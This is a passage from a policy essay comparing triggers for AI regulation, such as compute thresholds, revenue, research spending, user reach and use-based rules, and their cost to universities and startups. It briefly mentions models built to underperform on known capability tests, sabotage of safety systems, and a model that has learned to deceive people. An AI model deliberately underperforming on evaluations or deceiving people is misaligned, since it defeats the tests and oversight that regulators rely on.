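### Rules that cover every laboratory

American controls on dangerous pathogens are an example of how rules without a size threshold can affect academic research. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces them to 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail. At first the rules applied only to laboratories that shipped or received the listed germs. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress extended the rules to every laboratory that possessed the germs.

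A laboratory now has to register with the government, meet security standards and accept inspections. Anyone who handles the germs must submit fingerprints and pass a background check. A two-person laboratory needs the same clearance as a national institute. By the end of 2012, more than 400 institutions and 13,000 people had registered.

Elizabeth Casman's research group examined papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. According to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, the number of anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3. More researchers also left the field from year to year, which did not happen in the comparison group of scientists studying a common bacterium.

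The total number of papers still rose, new authors arrived and more institutions worked together. Governments had greatly increased funding for the subject after the attacks, and some of the money would have gone into buildings and equipment that produce no papers for years. The rules probably account for part of the fall in papers per dollar, but the figures cannot separate their effect from that of the sudden funding.

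Very little of this carries over to AI. The pathogen rules apply to possession, so a laboratory has to comply before it can begin an experiment. The AI Act exempts research until a developer puts the model on the market, and below 10^25 FLOP it requires documents rather than guards and background checks. The closest AI equivalent to the pathogen rules would be a law requiring every university to register before downloading a model.

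Open-source developers had a similar fear while the EU was negotiating the Act. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes language models, joined Hugging Face, GitHub and three other organisations in criticising the European Parliament's draft. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* objects to a "one-size-fits-all approach" under which a volunteer project would need a quality management system and perhaps outside auditors. Developers would also have had to keep documents for ten years, although EleutherAI itself had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group without being a legal entity.

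The coalition asked lawmakers to put basic duties on all such models and to reserve the heavier ones for models that were commercial or exceeded some threshold. So small developers themselves wanted a threshold, and the final Act is close to their proposal. They also asked that uploading a model to a public repository not count as placing it on the market, but the Commission now lists a first upload as an example of placing a model on the market.

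### What outside researchers gain from disclosure

The duties also produce information that other researchers can use. EleutherAI's paper gives an example from 2022, when a journalist found that Lensa, an app that turns photographs into artistic portraits, made sexualised pictures of women. The app used Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on a public dataset, so the journalist could search the dataset and find pictures that encouraged this behaviour. Proprietary models are known to have similar biases, but outsiders cannot trace them in this way.

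Other research depends on even fuller disclosure. EleutherAI released 16 language models, with 154 saved versions of each, all trained on the same data in the same order, so that researchers could study how a model memorises a text or acquires a bias. Direct access has also let researchers correct misleading test results, which is much harder when only the developer can run the model.

The law requires less than this. The EU's data summary lists the main sources but does not provide the data, so a summary alone would have shown the journalist which public dataset to look in but would not have let them search for pictures. The technical documentation goes to the authorities and to firms that build on the model, so most academics will never see it. In the United States, the largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, and researchers at Oxford have already used such documents to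 compare companies' practices with the EU's code.

Even modest disclosure would help, because the leading companies publish so little. Erben and colleagues write that developers rarely report their training compute. They found that, among developers of the new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had described its methods in detail. They had to base much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with company employees.

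More academics could benefit from disclosure than are likely to have to disclose anything themselves, because few of them train large models from scratch. A data summary from one large developer could be useful to hundreds of groups that will never have to write one. Nobody has estimated the size of this benefit, and it depends on how much developers reveal. A company that fears a copyright claim has good reason to be vague, and by August 2026 some companies had not published the EU's data form at all.

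## Would a different trigger burden small developers less?

A law that applied only to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research would burden small developers less, because it would exempt universities and nearly all startups, including most of those that train above 10^25 FLOP. A law based on tests of each model's abilities would probably cost small developers more than the present rules, because someone would have to test the models to find out which ones are exempt. Most critics of compute thresholds are concerned instead that compute is a poor measure of risk, and a better measure would not always be cheaper for a university or a startup.

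### How well does compute measure risk?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number to sort models by danger. Small models often beat far larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data and training methods, many of which add little compute. A count of operations also doesn't distinguish a model trained to refuse dangerous requests from one without that training.

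Hooker objects that a single threshold may penalise multilingual models, because a model needs more compute for each language it covers. The public Apertus project used text in more than 1,800 languages. If Hooker is right, Apertus gained less ability in any one language from its 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP than an English-only model would gain in English from the same compute, yet EU law treats the two alike.

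Later criticism focuses on compute that developers and users spend after training. A model can often give better answers if it reasons at length or tries a problem many times. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for converting this extra effort into training compute, which amounts to:

equivalent training compute ≈ actual training compute × (increase in compute per answer)^0.7

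By this rule, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would match one trained with 10^25 if it used about twice as much compute per answer, and one trained with 10^26 if it used 56 times as much. The rule has limits, because many techniques stop helping after a certain point and developers need time to find better ones. But Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

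*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives initial training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong. It mentions compute at the time of use and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The European Commission's method should count compute used for reinforcement learning but not compute at the time of use.

A law that counted compute at the time of use would be awkward because the same model could fall under the rules for one customer but not for another. Ord therefore suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from extra compute per answer. That would follow risk more closely, but 10^24 FLOP costs only about $1.4–2.1 million. A university consortium with a model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP would come under the rules as soon as it trained the model to reason.

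Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with an index of several measures and give extra scrutiny to the top 5–10% of models each year. Like indexing the threshold to the largest runs, this would suit small developers. But regulators would need scores for every model to rank them, and the result would depend on which models they ranked. Among the 324 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, the top 5–10% would be 16 to 32 models, about as many as it found above 10^25. If regulators also ranked the many small models that people upload to public repositories, the top 10% would include far more developers.

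### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. Each of these links is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that it is still good enough for choosing which models deserve attention, as long as it is not used to decide which safety measures the developer must take. Developers and regulators would test the selected models, and the required safety measures would depend on the results.

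American environmental regulators already work this way. They check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. They use a rough measure to trigger an inexpensive step, then a better one to decide whether to take the expensive step.

The first measure also has to be available early, as compute is. A developer can test a model's abilities only once training is under way and count users only after release. Heim and Koessler make a first attempt at ranking eleven possible measures, using their own judgement. Compute scores only medium for correlation with risk, but it is the only measure that scores high on all of ease of measurement, resistance to evasion, outside verification and correlation with cost.

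The Institute for Law & AI takes the same position in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which treats the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support compute thresholds if lawmakers design them well, some would avoid them, and some would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

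The filter argument is convincing when the first step is cheap. President Biden's executive order required only reports, but the EU's upper tier also requires safety measures. Heim and Koessler concede that these duties may appear to go beyond what they recommend, and they hoped that codes of practice would adjust the measures to the test results. For a startup just above 10^25 FLOP, this first step costs roughly €0.7–4 million in the first year. Their argument therefore supports reducing the duties in the first step at least as much as it supports using compute as the trigger.

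They also expected that improvements after the main training run would not let a model skip several generations. That soon looked doubtful, because in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). Training o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations.

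### Three developers under each trigger

Three hypothetical developers make the alternatives easier to compare. A university consortium has trained an open-weight model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It spends $30 million a year on AI, and its member universities have a combined revenue of well over $500 million. A startup has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, has $20 million in sales and spends $150 million a year on research. A rich company has sales of $50 billion and spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. Its best model took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but it rivals the leading models and has millions of users.

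| Trigger | University consortium | Startup | Rich company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Exempt | Caught | Exempt |
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Revenue above $500 million | Caught, if the universities' income counts | Exempt | Caught |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Exempt | Exempt | Caught |
| Dangerous or leading abilities in tests | Must test first, probably exempt | Must test first, could go either way | Must test first, probably caught |
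| At least 10,000 registered business users | Hard to count | Caught if its product sells | Caught |
| High-risk use | Exempt if it only publishes the model | Depends on its product | Depends on its product |
| Compute above 10^25 and revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Compute above 10^25 or research spending above $1 billion | Exempt | Caught | Caught |
| Compute above 10^23 and research spending above $1 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Caught |

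The EU's present threshold gives the oddest result, because it covers only the startup. The Commission could cover the rich company's model only by designating it individually. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt the startup but still not cover the company.

### Testing what models can do

A law could apply directly to models with dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns that this would hurt the small firms that critics of thresholds want to protect. Without a threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous, which the article says would be "a death knell for many startups".

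The Future Society estimated that internal and external evaluations would cost about €464,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €621,000 for one trained with 10^25. Testing all 324 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^23 FLOP would cost about €150 million at €464,000 each, while testing only the 33 above 10^25 would cost about €20 million at €621,000 each. A small developer that had spent $200,000 on its training run would have to pay more than twice that amount for evaluations to show that the model was harmless.

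A shorter test that took ten days of an expert's time would cost about €30,000 per model, or about €10 million for all 324 models. That is less than the cost of testing the largest 33 thoroughly, though it would still add 15% to the cost of a $200,000 run. But a short test is weak evidence of safety, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Heim and Koessler add that a company could design its model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure.

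*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also points out that a developer cannot reliably know what a model can do until the model is trained. If the rules depended on capabilities, a startup would have to raise money and rent chips without knowing which rules would apply.

Lawmakers could avoid universal testing by imposing duties only after someone discovers a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. A public body could spare small developers the expense by running and paying for the tests itself, but it would need many more expert staff than the EU's AI Office has.

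The defenders are therefore mostly right about replacing the compute threshold with tests, but their argument does not apply to every alternative. A trigger based on a company's finances can exempt a startup without any test of its model.

### Looking at the company

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on research spending. Ball, a policy writer, had earlier argued that compute thresholds were ineffective. The paper's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

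Their main reason is that many risks come from how a company works rather than from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have hundreds of small models work together, each below a compute threshold. Regulators supervise banks for a similar reason, since a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug law can focus on the product because a medicine does not usually change after it leaves the factory.

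Under a company-based law, regulators would also avoid difficult decisions about whether a failed training run counts, how to treat a model that keeps learning while people use it, and when an updated model becomes a new one. The company could report regularly on everything it was training or running.

The main advantage for small developers of a trigger based on revenue or research spending is that the duties begin only when a company can easily pay for them. A first-year compliance cost of $4 million is 0.8% of $500 million in revenue and 0.4% of $1 billion in research spending. Cheaper chips also make it easier for small developers to reach a FLOP threshold, but not a dollar threshold.

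A revenue test is simpler than a research-spending test, but it can cover a university with a large income and a modest model, and miss a company that trains frontier models on investors' money. A research-spending test avoids both problems. A revenue test protects startups better than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it makes no difference to the large majority of them, which train far below that level.

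Both tests can miss a small company with a powerful model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives DeepSeek as an example. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and that they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier. They are less worried about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one and would have few companies to watch.

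### Counting users

The more people rely on a biased or faulty model, the more harm it does, even if it is far from the most advanced. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how widely a model is used in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, including through other companies' software. Providers would start reporting a model's reach once it passed a certain level. The proposal would complement the compute threshold and is meant to keep the reporting burden low.

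The Commission can already consider reach when deciding whether to designate an individual model as posing systemic risk. According to RTR, Austria's communications regulator, the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption alone does not impose the stricter duties. As an automatic trigger, 10,000 users would be quite low, because a startup with that many business customers each paying €20 a month would have annual sales of only €2.4 million. The EU's law on online platforms sets its threshold for very large platforms at 45 million monthly users, which few startups ever reach.

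A trigger based on the number of users would let a startup with no customers yet train a large model without facing the duties. But the startup could not plan for the duties as easily, because it would not know in advance how popular the model would be. The university consortium would have trouble counting its users, because people who download its weights do not have to tell it how they use them, and one download might serve a single student or a company with a million customers. A user count also comes too late for some risks, such as the theft of a dangerous model before its release.

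### Regulating uses instead of models

Supporters of use-based rules want the law to apply only when somebody uses AI for a sensitive purpose such as hiring or lending, leaving developers free to experiment. Under such rules, a university that trained and published a general model would have no duties, however much compute it used.

The burden would move to the firms that use the model, which include far more startups than the firms that train large models do. As a warning, Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected people's access to services or jobs. They argue that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. But they also say the bill excluded users that count as small businesses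 under federal rules, so the example fits a medium-sized firm better.

Use-based rules also come too late for dangers that arise in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, a firm that buys access to it is unlikely to notice.

### Combining compute with money

The effect of combining compute with revenue or spending depends on whether a developer has to meet both conditions or only one.

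If the EU required both 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, the startup in the table would be exempt, but so would the rich company with the efficient model. If either 10^25 FLOP or $1 billion in research spending were enough, the law would cover the company, but it would still cover the startup. Requiring both high spending and a lower amount of compute, such as 10^23 FLOP, would be better for small developers. Of the three developers, only the company would be covered, and big spenders that train no large models would be exempt.

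Nobody would examine the startup's model under this rule either, although it took more than twice as much compute as the company's. A law with two levels could reduce that risk. Every developer above 10^25 FLOP would notify the regulator and report serious incidents, but only those with large research budgets would need permanent safety staff and outside evaluations. The startup would save most of the €0.7–4 million, and the regulator would still know about the model and could test it. California, New York and Illinois have a version of this arrangement with a compute threshold ten times as high.

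*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that open models may need a lower compute threshold for some duties, because other people can train them further. This lower threshold would shift part of the burden back to universities and non-profits, which publish their model weights more often than companies do.

In the EU, a spending or revenue test would probably need a new law. The Commission can add "benchmarks and indicators" to the compute threshold on its own, but the AI Act defines systemic risk by what a model can do and how widely its effects spread, and a startup's small budget is weak evidence of either.
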